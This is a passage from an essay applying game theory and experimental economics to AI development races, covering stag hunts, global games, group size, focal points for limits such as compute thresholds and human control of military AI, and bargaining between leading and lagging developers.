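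Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything that player earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the maximum risk, *p*, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe. If *p* is 60%, a winner who played Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30% chance of losing everything.

Suppose first that each player picks one action and sticks to it. The average payoffs to the player choosing the row are:

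| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 121.6(1 − *p*) | 68(1 − *p*) |

Two Safe players tie, so each gets 50 from the prize and 9 from the rounds. A Safe player facing an Unsafe one loses the race and gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. The Unsafe player gets 100 + 9 × 2.4 = 121.6 if no setback occurs.

Mutual safety is stable when 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − *p*), which means *p* is at least about 0.515. Mutual unsafety is stable when 68(1 − *p*) ≥ 5.4, which means *p* is at most about 0.921. When *p* is between these two values, both outcomes are stable and the game is a stag hunt. When *p* is between about 0.13 and 0.515, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

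Within the stag hunt, a player loses 59 − 121.6(1 − *p*) by leaving mutual safety and 68(1 − *p*) − 5.4 by leaving mutual unsafety. These losses are equal when *p* is about 0.66, so Unsafe is risk-dominant below that point and Safe above it. The critical belief is 0.68 when *p* is 0.6 and 0.40 when *p* is 0.7. If the danger rises by ten percentage points, a player who needed strong reassurance that the other would play Safe would therefore play Safe at even odds.

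### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each pair played with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The table compares the theory for players who stick to one action with how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on:

| Maximum risk | Stable outcomes | Critical belief for playing Safe | Unsafe choices |
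|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Unsafe only | none is high enough | 64% |
| 60% | Safe and Unsafe | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | Safe and Unsafe | 3% | 56% |

The two researchers preregistered the prediction that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%. They found no difference, although the critical belief falls from 68% to 3%. People did choose Unsafe significantly more often at 10%, in a version the researchers added later. Players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

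Part of the explanation may be that people could respond to each other, which makes unconditional safety easy to exploit. Suppose one player always chooses Safe, and the other opens with one Unsafe move and then copies the rival's previous move. After nine rounds, the copier is half a step ahead. It has earned 110.4 units, including the prize, and even at a maximum risk of 90% its chance of a setback is 10%. Its expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout.

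Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added two strategies to the analysis, one that opens with Safe and then copies the other side, and one that opens with Unsafe and then copies. With these included, always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 60%, the only stable strategies are always playing Unsafe and opening with Unsafe before copying. At 90%, the only stable strategy is opening with Safe before copying, which produces safe play as long as both sides use it. Adding the copying strategies can thus explain Unsafe play at 60%. At 90%, however, the analysis favours Safe with or without them, yet people chose Unsafe more than half the time. Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance describes that behaviour well.

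In an exploratory analysis, when a player had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. That may overstate the effect of the rival's move, because some pairs were more inclined to play Unsafe throughout. The analysis planned in advance accounts for such differences between pairs. Its estimate is about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

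The paper's title refers to how people behaved when they fell behind. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step behind was associated with roughly a third higher odds of playing Unsafe. This fits the worry that a laggard will cut corners to catch up. But the estimate is statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed versions of the main analysis, and the pattern disappears or slightly reverses after a player's own Unsafe move. A real effect could be hard to detect in these data because people who often play Unsafe tend to get ahead by doing so. The finding is not yet firm evidence about laggards, but it is a reason to run an experiment that puts players behind at random.

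The experiment also leaves out shared danger. A participant who lost the race could not suffer a setback, so holding back alone was safer than it would be in an AI race.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had language models play the same race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The seven models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

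Models also differed in what they responded to. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. The payoffs favor this switch, but people failed to make it. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe between 12% and 15% of the time at every level of risk. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, the rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice.

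Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33% of the time when it was in last place and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. But when the prompt described the company's executive as risk-seeking, the leaders played Unsafe more often than the players in last place. Adding players had no consistent effect on either model they tested.

Changing the prompt could affect play more than any feature of the game. Among the models that Pham and colleagues tested with a range of descriptions of an executive, moving from the most cautious executive to the boldest raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points. When they tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the race, it recalled the rules 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They call their findings exploratory. A government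 using such a model for advice on a real race would have to worry about how its officials had worded the instructions.

### How small doubts about the danger can remove restraint

The calculations above assume that both players know *p*, but developers have to estimate the danger from AI, and their estimates differ. In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced global games, in which each player receives a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs. In the two-player case, even tiny errors in these estimates can rule out every outcome except the risk-dominant one. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin later used global games to explain currency crises.

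Suppose two developers must choose once between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe, with the payoffs from the race experiment. Before they get their readings, every value of *p* seems equally likely. Each developer's reading is off by at most one percentage point in either direction, and the two errors are independent. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A developer whose reading is below 51.5% plays Unsafe, because Unsafe then pays better whatever the rival does.
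2. A developer whose reading is 51.6% would play Safe only if it were more than 99% sure that its rival would too. But there is roughly a 45% chance that the rival's reading is below 51.5%, in which case the rival plays Unsafe. So this developer also plays Unsafe.
3. Both developers can work this out, so the same argument applies to a slightly higher reading, and then to a higher one still. A developer at the edge of the range where Unsafe is certain gives its rival at least an even chance of being inside it. The range therefore keeps growing for as long as even odds favour Unsafe, which is up to about 66%.
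4. The same reasoning works downwards from the top. Above 92.1%, a developer plays Safe whatever its rival does. Just below that, it needs only slight confidence in its rival, and it has about an even chance of a Safe rival. Safe therefore spreads down to about 66%.

For almost every reading, only one outcome remains, which is Unsafe below 66% and Safe above it. The risk-dominant outcome also changes at 66%.

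If both developers knew that *p* was exactly 60%, mutual safety would be stable. But suppose each only gets a reading of 60% and can be sure that the true figure lies between 59% and 61%. Mutual safety is better for both throughout that range, yet both play Unsafe because they lack common knowledge. A developer with a reading of 60% knows that its rival's reading might be 58%. A rival with a reading of 58% would have to allow for the first developer having 56%, and so on. After five such steps, or more if the readings are more accurate, the chain reaches 50%, where Unsafe is the best choice whatever the rival does.

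The argument requires a level of danger low enough that a developer would race whatever its rival did, and another high enough that it would pace whatever its rival did. For AI, the upper level may not exist. If a developer that stops alone shares in any disaster its rival causes, greater danger doesn't in itself make stopping alone worthwhile. The chain of reasoning would then still rule out pacing when the danger was below the risk-dominance line but could no longer rule out racing above it, so private doubt would only work against restraint.

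The developers must also rely mainly on their private readings. Morris and Shin showed that a sufficiently precise public estimate can restore both equilibria, because each developer then has a good idea of what the other believes. And they must choose once, at the same time. In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, a leader that can observe its rival and quickly resume racing risks much less by pacing first.

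Crawford objects that global games require a longer chain of inferences than people usually manage in experiments, and presumably outside them. He also finds that Carlsson and van Damme's version for many players can reproduce either of two experimental findings, the effect of group size on cooperation or the tendency of groups to settle on one outcome, but not both at once. *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games* reports that uncertainty about the number of players affected behaviour more than private uncertainty about the payoffs did, and produced behaviour closer to the theory's prediction. Global games are therefore more useful for showing that restraint can be fragile than for predicting exactly when it will fail.

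### The number of developers

The best-known evidence on group size comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). In groups of 14 to 16, each person chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Each player earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times their own effort. The experimenters announced the lowest effort after every round.

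Each player got $1.30 if everyone chose effort level 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 got only $0.10. Any effort level was an equilibrium if everyone chose it, because raising effort alone cost the player money without any benefit, while lowering it alone reduced everyone's payoff. All seven equilibria were stable, and everyone preferred the one at 7.

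Crawford reports that 31% of players in the large groups began at an effort level of 7 and only 2% began at 1. The groups still drifted towards 1, the worst equilibrium for everybody. The few cautious players set the result for everyone else, who then cut their own effort. When the minimum was still above 1, it usually fell again in the next round.

The same people then played in pairs, with a new partner each round. This time 37% started at 7, and their choices showed little or no trend, rather than falling as they had in the large group. This was a hard test for pairs because changing partners gave them no chance to build a record together, whereas developers face the same rivals year after year.

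The payoff formula was the same in both treatments, so group size made high effort riskier. If the only options are effort levels 1 and 7, choosing 7 is worthwhile when the chance that everyone else chooses 7 is at least one half. A player in a pair therefore needs to be at least 50% sure of one person, while a player in a group of 15 needs to be about 95% sure of each of the 14 others, assuming they choose independently.

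An AI race has a similar structure if the danger depends on the most advanced developer, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, because the least restrained developer then determines the danger. In the stag hunt with a critical belief of two thirds, if pacing is worthwhile only when every other developer paces, each of two developers must be 67% sure that the other will pace. With five developers, the number of people Katja Grace thinks would have to agree, each must be about 90% sure of each of the other four. With ten, the figure is about 96%. A new laboratory close to the frontier can therefore undermine restraint among the existing ones even if no one's preferences change. These figures would be lower if developers' decisions were correlated, for instance because they all acted on the same public signal.

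Large groups do much better when one holdout cannot spoil the result. In another of van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's experiments, nine people played a similar game in which payoffs depended on the median effort instead of the minimum. Groups stayed at whatever median they started with, which was usually below the best available, but they did not fall to the lowest effort. For an agreement on AI, the number of developers matters less than how many could each create the danger alone. The agreement would resemble the median game if it could tolerate a few fast developers, perhaps because they were too far behind to move the frontier.

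The three economists later auctioned nine places in the median game among 18 people. All eight groups reached the best equilibrium within a few rounds, whereas none of the six groups that played without an auction did. The bidding drove the price so high that only the best equilibrium would repay it, so paying it showed that a player expected the others to choose high effort. A costly step that makes sense only if everyone paces, such as cancelling a large order of chips, could similarly show that a developer expects the others to pace. But the auction also kept the more pessimistic bidders out of the game, so they could not affect its outcome, whereas a developer that stays out of an agreement can go on racing.

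## Focal points and where a line on AI development could be drawn

Payoff dominance and risk dominance compare equilibria by their payoffs alone. But two developers that are both willing to pace must also have the same limit in mind. If one caps its training runs and the other keeps its AI out of weapons, each may keep to its own limit and think the other is racing.

People can often settle on the same option without discussing it. The economist Thomas Schelling tested this on a few dozen people for *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). In one puzzle, two people have to meet in New York City on a given day, but they haven't agreed on a place or time and can't contact each other. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon. When Schelling asked for heads or tails, 36 people said heads and 6 said tails,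 so two people drawn at random from that group would have matched about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if they had tossed coins.

The information booth is a focal point, because each person goes there expecting the other to find it obvious. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that when a game has several equilibria, anything in the players' shared culture, history or surroundings that draws attention to one of them can lead everyone to expect it. Each player then does best to go along with it.

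A focal point works better if it is the only one of its kind. On a map with one house and many crossroads, 11 people chose the house and would have met there. The four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

Focal points also work when interests partly conflict, a situation Schelling called tacit bargaining. In another puzzle, the players command opposing armies. Each wants as much land as possible but wants to avoid a battle, which breaks out if their lines overlap or leave a gap. Most players on both sides drew their line along the river. The 15 who didn't drew 14 different lines, and only 1 of the 56 possible pairings among them would have avoided a battle.

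Schelling argued that obvious stopping places matter even when the parties can negotiate openly, as governments and AI companies can. Each side would usually rather concede a little more than have no deal, and each knows this about the other, so almost any position looks as if it could give way. A negotiator who has demanded 60% can retreat to 50% and hold firm there, but one who retreats to 49% seems likely to keep conceding.

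For the same reason, limits in war tend to rest on differences of kind rather than degree. In the Second World War, Germany and the Western Allies kept to a largely unspoken agreement not to use poison gas against each other on the battlefield. A total ban needed no explanation, while a rule permitting some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. In Korea, the line ran between atomic weapons and all others, and Schelling thought a limit on the size of atomic weapons would have been much harder to establish.

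In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, cooperation collapsed when nobody knew where the danger began. A line that everyone recognises could help, because even a step that adds very little risk may end the agreement if it crosses that line. Schelling made a similar point about war, where the sides may keep to a rule because they might not find another in time if they broke it.

### How people find the same answer

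*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) compared people who just picked an answer to a question with people who were trying to match a partner's answer. Those who were trying to match did so more often, so the same things coming to mind can't be the only reason they matched.

Economists say an answer has primary salience if it comes to mind when nothing depends on the choice. A player who wants to match another player's answer may instead use secondary salience, choosing whatever seems likely to come to the other player's mind. Or the player may use Schelling salience, looking for a rule that singles out one answer, such as meeting at the most famous landmark in Paris. That answer need not be the first that comes to mind.

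*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design, asking people to name a letter or a city, for example. People who earned money by matching gave the same answer 31% of the time. That is high for a question with hundreds of possible answers, but it is below the critical belief of two thirds in the stag hunt, while the 75% for heads or tails is above it. A short list of candidate lines may therefore help developers coordinate even before they agree on one.

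Two theories try to explain how people coordinate. In level-*k* reasoning, a level-0 player chooses without thinking about the other player, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed the theory of team reasoning, in which each player asks "what should we do?", finds the rule that would work best if both followed it, and follows that rule.

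The theories are hard to tell apart because they often predict the same choice. For example, suppose two players are trying to meet on a map with one house and nine crossroads. If a level-0 player is equally likely to head for the house or for some crossroads, a level-1 player has a one-in-two chance of a meeting at the house and a one-in-18 chance at any particular crossroads. Team reasoning also favours the house, because players who both follow the rule "go to the house" always meet, while players who both follow "go to a crossroads" meet one time in nine. According to *Focal Points Revisited* (2017), it is well established that people coordinate on focal points, but not firmly established how they do so.

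In 2010, Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues tested the theories against each other with experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants had to pick an option, guess what someone else had picked, or coordinate with a partner. If people coordinate by predicting each other's unreflective choices, they should give similar answers when told to guess and when told to coordinate. A reanalysis in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) found that people in Amsterdam who were told to coordinate switched to a different kind of answer and matched more often, which fits team reasoning. Bardsley and colleagues found that a close relative of level-*k* reasoning fitted the Nottingham results better.

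A line must already be prominent if developers reason by levels. Developers who reason as a team may settle on a less familiar line because it would work better, but only if they see the race as a shared problem.

### What a line on AI would need

A line is usable only if no other line is similarly prominent. Suppose two limits are equally prominent, one stricter than the other, and a developer considers its rival to be racing if the rival keeps only to the looser one. With a critical belief of two thirds, the developer needs to be 67% sure that its rival has the stricter limit in mind, but it can be only 50% sure if both limits are equally likely. It will therefore choose the looser limit, even if both developers would have preferred the stricter one.

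Everyone must also be able to see where the line is and whether someone has crossed it. A line that a developer can shift by small steps will fail even if everyone can see it, because no single step seems worth ending the agreement over. Both sides must also understand the line the same way. As Schelling pointed out, only people trained in mathematics would think of meeting at the centre of gravity of an irregular area. A line agreed between the United States and China has to mean the same thing in English and Chinese, and under both legal systems.

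These properties help the parties recognise a line, but whether it is worth keeping still depends on the payoffs. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* notes that labels and other clues are very effective when all players receive the same payoff in every equilibrium. Unequal payoffs can make these clues less effective.

### Training compute and automated research

Lawmakers have most often drawn lines using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of such models to assess and reduce those risks, among other duties. In the United States, President Biden's executive order set the threshold for reporting to the government at 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked the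 order. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also uses 10²⁶. None of these rules forbids developers from crossing its threshold.

Numbers mean the same thing in every language, and powers of ten are natural places to draw a line. When Schelling's respondents had to name the same sum of money to win it, 38 of 41 chose a power of ten. But they chose several different powers, and only 12 people gave the most popular answer, $1,000,000. Compute thresholds have the same weakness, since 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ are equally round. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services contain no compute threshold that could favor one over the other.

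Compute is also a matter of degree. A developer could exceed a limit of 10²⁵ operations by 10% and call the difference trivial, or dispute which operations count. California, for example, counts later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model). Two developers that counted differently could each believe they were under the limit, and neither could check the other's total from the finished model.

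The line could also be drawn at a capability, such as fully automated AI research, in which AI systems produce better AI systems without people. This would address the danger that development could accelerate beyond human control. But automation arrives task by task, so the line is less sharp than it sounds. A company could hand over almost all of the work, keep one researcher to approve the results, and argue that its research was not fully automated. The simplest rule, corresponding to "no gas", would ban any use of AI in AI research, but developers already use AI to write code. A rival would also struggle to see how a company divides work between people and machines.

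One advantage of a compute line over a capability line is that a developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it, but may discover a new capability only after the model exists. A capability line therefore needs a warning point well short of it, and the parties would have to agree on that point too.

### Human control of weapons

The United States and China have come closest to a shared line on the military use of AI. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That line meets most of the requirements because it concerns one kind of decision, allows no exceptions, and doesn't depend on how capable the AI is.

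Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. The understanding is broader than the one reached in Lima but less definite. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". In a third version, no major military operation should be launched "without a human being involved". "Major" and "involved" are both matters of degree. An officer is involved whether they spend an hour examining a proposed strike or seconds approving a list of targets.

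VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. It also quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, who warned that without clearly defined limits, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure. The Chinese account was worded differently and referred to AI in general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control". Similar wording had already appeared in September in the headline of Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), an article on the wider dialogue between the two countries.

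The leaders found it easier to put an older formula in writing. On the same trip, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had adopted those words in 1985. Schelling observed that precedents often influence negotiations more than their logical importance justifies. The Lima commitment could be a similar precedent for AI, and repeating it in writing would give both sides the same wording.

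Even a precise rule about weapons would not slow AI development. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and he wanted American laboratories to keep their lead. The two governments may have accepted this line because it barely affects their ability to compete. The agreement is evidence that they can recognise a common limit, but only weak evidence that they would accept one on how fast they develop AI.

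### A complete halt

A ban on all further training of AI models would be the closest equivalent of "no gas". It would be easy to translate, and there is no neighbouring value to which the limit could shift. But few proposals go that far. VOA quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, as calling on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". The pause would need a definition of "advanced", which again requires compute or capability thresholds, and the ban would need a way to tell when a system is about to become superintelligent.

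The word "superintelligence" no longer has one clear meaning, even in English. Ansari uses it for something that does not yet exist, whereas the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI in general. Some readers could therefore take a treaty banning superintelligence as a limit on future systems, and others as the end of the whole AI industry.

A complete halt is also harder to sustain because it costs the developers more. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, joint pacing at the speed of safety was worth 0.4 per unit of initial profit, and joint racing was worth about 0.345. If both firms stopped permanently at the safety threshold, they would earn constant profits with no danger, which would be worth about 0.333 at the same discount rate of 3. The firms would therefore prefer pacing to racing, and racing to a permanent halt. A temporary halt would cost them less,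 but they would need to agree on when to restart.

The American government is a more immediate obstacle. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, although he added that "we have to watch it".

### A clear line in the wrong place

A limit on training compute is easy to recognise but may be in the wrong place, because compute is a good measure of danger only while more compute reliably means more dangerous capabilities. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched by one trained under a limit of 10²⁵ in a little over three years. Developers can also make a trained model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training total. A fixed limit would then permit dangerous systems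 while still restricting large but harmless ones.

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the parties can revise an imperfect line. The European Commission can change the threshold in the AI Act, and California's law provides for annual recommendations on whether to update its definitions. Schelling's work offers some support for starting with an imperfect line, since the limits that stabilise a conflict need not be fair or convenient, and a better-designed limit is useless unless both sides recognise it.

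However, revision is much harder between rivals than within one legal system. Each side will want the change that suits it, and while they argue, neither can be sure which limit the other is following. A line that has already moved once may also look less like a place to stop. The parties could reduce both problems by agreeing at the outset how to revise the limit. For example, they could agree to lower a compute limit by a factor of ten on a fixed date unless both sides agreed otherwise. The new limit would still be a power of ten, and if the parties disagreed, they would know which limit applied.

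A limit on AI development works only if it is reasonably close to the level at which development becomes dangerous. A limit far above that level gives the parties false reassurance, and one far below it gives them a strong reason to leave the agreement. Between those extremes, a rough limit that everyone understands is probably better than a precise one that each side would interpret for itself.

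### Whether language models find the same focal points

Governments and companies may take advice from language models or let them negotiate, so it matters whether the models choose the same focal points. Ballestero and colleagues tested 16 models on the same questions as people. When the task was to give the same answer, copies of the same model matched 72% of the time on average, against 31% for people. Pairs of different models also did better than people, but by a smaller margin. This similarity was a handicap when the task was to give different answers, because copies still matched 27% of the time, against 3.5% for people.

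Models that agree with each other may still disagree with people. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the questions from the Amsterdam and Nottingham experiments. The models studied most closely were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to choose the middle option. They also consistently failed tasks that required numerical common sense, which is a reason for caution about using models to find a natural compute limit.

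Telling the models to reason for longer did not help and sometimes made them match less often, because long explanations could end in an arbitrary choice such as the first option on a shuffled list. Aharon and colleagues got much better results with a simpler instruction, which asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans. The models then matched each other at least as often as people did on both sets of questions.

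## Disagreement over which agreement to reach

Two developers may recognise the same possible limits and still want different ones, because the limit they choose affects who is ahead while it lasts. Suppose a leader and a laggard both prefer any agreement to racing. The leader wants a freeze, under which each stays at its present level of capability, but the laggard wants a common ceiling at the leader's level so that it can catch up.

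In the numerical example in Fudenberg and Koh's later model, the leader's capability is 0.20 and the laggard's is 0.10. Under the model's profit formula, a freeze would earn the leader 1.35 and the laggard 1.00 per unit of time, while a ceiling of 0.20 would earn each of them 1.22 once the laggard had caught up. Compared with the freeze, the ceiling lowers the leader's profit by about a tenth and raises the laggard's by more than a fifth. The ceiling adds no danger in the model, where danger depends only on the most advanced firm, but in practice a second company at the frontier is a second place where an accident or a theft could happen.

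Each side can call its own proposal fair, because a freeze requires both to stop on the same day and a ceiling holds both to the same limit.

The result is a battle of the sexes in which the two sides race if they fail to agree. The payoffs below are illustrative and measure how much better each outcome is than racing, with the leader's first:

| | Laggard accepts the freeze | Laggard insists on the ceiling |
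|---|---|---|
| Leader insists on the freeze | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Leader accepts the ceiling | 0, 0 | 4, 6 |

Each side does best to give way only if it is at least 60% sure that the other will insist. Besides the two agreements, the game has an equilibrium in which each side chooses at random, insisting 60% of the time and otherwise giving way. The two sides then agree only 48% of the time, and each gets 2.4 on average, less than the 4 it would get from the agreement it likes less.

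### What ten cents did to a focal point

Schelling thought that even a player disadvantaged by a prominent cue would follow it, because both players expected it to prevail. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested how far this holds.

In an unpaid pilot in Chicago, researchers asked people to imagine choosing between the Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. Both players would get $100 if they chose the same building and nothing otherwise. 90% chose the Sears Tower, so two people drawn at random would have matched 82% of the time. The researchers then raised one player's reward to $101 for matching at the Sears Tower and the other's to $101 for matching at the AT&T Building. About 60% now chose the tower, which implies a match rate of about 52%. With $110 instead of $101, the match rate was 50%, the same as if both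 players had tossed coins.

In the main experiment, people played for real money and chose between X and Y. The instructions, which the researchers reprint in their *Web Appendix to “The Power of Focal Points is Limited”*, told players that matching was in the interest of both. Player 2 did better if both chose X, and Player 1 did better if both chose Y. The lecture slides of Crawford (2008), *Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking*, give these results:

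| Payoffs for matching | Player 1 chose X | Player 2 chose X | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference between the two players' payoffs reduced the share of pairs choosing the same option from 64% to 38%, well below what coin tosses would have achieved. Pairs often failed to match because most players in both roles chose the option that was better for the other person. When the difference was a dollar or more, most players instead chose the option that was better for themselves, which also led to mismatches.

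Crawford explains the reversal with a version of level-*k* reasoning. A level-0 player chooses the option that pays it more with a probability slightly above one half, say 0.52. A level-1 Player 1 therefore expects Player 2 to choose X, which pays Player 2 more, 52% of the time. When the two options differ by only ten cents for each player, choosing X is worth 0.52 × $5 = $2.60 to Player 1 and choosing Y is worth 0.48 × $5.10 ≈ $2.45, so Player 1 chooses X. If matching on Y pays Player 1 $6, choosing Y is worth $2.88, so Player 1 chooses Y. Level-1 players in the other role reason the same way. Level-2 players do the opposite of level-1 players, but Crawford assumes that they make up only 30% of players.

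This account reproduces the reversal only if *p* lies between 0.505 and 0.545, a narrow range inferred from the same results the account is meant to explain. A German replication confirmed the drop in matching but not the reversal. *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs* (van Elten and Penczynski, 2019) reports an experiment in which 142 students, in teams of two, explained their suggestions to their teammates in writing. The match rate fell from 93% with equal payoffs to 49% when one side stood to get 2% more, and it stayed near 50% with larger differences. At every payoff difference, a small majority in each role favoured the option that paid their own team more.

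The messages help explain the drop. When payoffs were equal, 48 of the 56 messages that considered the other team's thinking assumed that it would be drawn to X. When the payoffs differed by 2%, 9 of 92 did, while 70 assumed that the other team would want the option that paid it more. One player wrote that "for 4ct one can also give in", expected the other team to think so too, and so chose the option that favoured the player's own team.

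Adding a third option made matching harder still. Crawford and colleagues also had players choose among three slices of a pie, one of which differed from the others in colour and position. Van Elten and Penczynski report that players in this experiment matched 89% of the time when every slice paid both players the same, but only 31% and 25% of the time in two versions with unequal payoffs. Picking slices at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. A negotiation over AI would involve many more than three possible terms.

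Raising the stakes is unlikely to solve the problem. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reports that Parravano and Poulsen broadly replicated the X and Y results in 2015 with payoffs from a tenth to three times the original amounts. But all these players were strangers who could not talk to the people they were trying to match. The experiments show how well a label alone helps people coordinate when everyone can see whom it favours, whereas negotiators have other ways to reach agreement.

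### Cues that connect each side with a share

Some cues help people coordinate even when their interests conflict. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) had players claim items from a stock of valuable objects without communicating. Cues that did not affect payoffs, such as an object's position, linked particular objects to particular players and were powerful focal points. They increased the players' total gains even when no equal division was possible without waste and one player systematically got more than the other.

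Suppose a £6 disc lies near one player and a £5 disc lies near the other. Each player gets what they claim unless their claims overlap, in which case both get nothing. If each claims the disc nearer to them, they avoid a conflict, but one earns £1 more than the other.

In Crawford and colleagues' design, players had to pick the same label from a list that showed each player's payoff beside it. The letter X gave no reason for Player 2 to get the extra money. In the bargaining design, each player made a claim, and nearness suggested who should take what. The rule "take what is on your side" resembles familiar rules about property and borders, which people accept even when the shares are unequal. Because the two designs differ in several ways, comparing them cannot show which difference matters most.

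Later bargaining experiments were less encouraging. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019), players saw only their own payoffs, which might have made it easier to follow the cue. They still took those payoffs into account, although this could not help them coordinate, and the cues had only small effects on how often they coordinated. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni and Sugden, 2025) found that people were more likely to claim nearby discs than distant ones, and found some evidence that players favoured by the layout sometimes declined the advantage.

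A 1992 experiment by Mehta and colleagues, described in a review by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, shows similar reluctance. Two players were each dealt four cards from a pack of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, and each player demanded a share. If the demands came to more than £10, neither got anything. When each player held two aces, 95% demanded £5. Among players who held three, 52% still demanded £5 and only 12% demanded £7.50. Among those who held one, 48% demanded £5 and 33% demanded £2.50. The number of aces players held affected their demands, but an equal share remained the most common demand.

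In an AI negotiation, a freeze is the proposal that lets each side keep what it already has. It also requires no number, whereas a ceiling must be set at a particular level. Both features probably make the freeze more prominent. But the laggard can appeal to equality, which is also a strong focal point, and a leader that expects this may accept less than a complete freeze.

### Two theories that choose different agreements

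Game theory does not settle whose terms should prevail. Suppose one agreement gives the leader a payoff of 12 and the laggard 1, another gives each of them 4, and both get nothing if they choose different agreements. Neither agreement is payoff-dominant, because each side prefers a different one.

In Harsanyi and Selten's theory, the risk-dominant agreement is the one with the larger product of the two sides' losses. That product is 12 × 1 = 12 for the lopsided agreement and 4 × 4 = 16 for the even one, so their theory selects the even agreement.

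Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, follow a path of equilibria instead. Each player chooses probabilities that maximise λ times its expected payoff plus the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. The logarithms penalise a player for giving any option a probability near zero. When λ is 0, payoffs have no effect, so each player gives every option the same probability. Dong and Zhang then raise λ, which gives payoffs more weight, and trace where the equilibria lead.

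With two players, the path leads to the agreement whose payoffs have the largest sum of square roots. That sum is √12 + √1 ≈ 4.46 for the lopsided agreement and √4 + √4 = 4 for the even one, so this method selects the lopsided agreement.

The reason is that the leader has more to gain from its favourite agreement than the laggard has from blocking it. When each side is equally likely to choose either agreement, the leader's expected payoff is 6 from choosing the lopsided agreement and 2 from choosing the even one, while the laggard's is 0.5 and 2. The leader therefore starts to favour the lopsided agreement more strongly than the laggard resists it. Once the leader is more than 80% likely to choose that agreement, the laggard does better by choosing it too, because it would probably get nothing by holding out for the even one.

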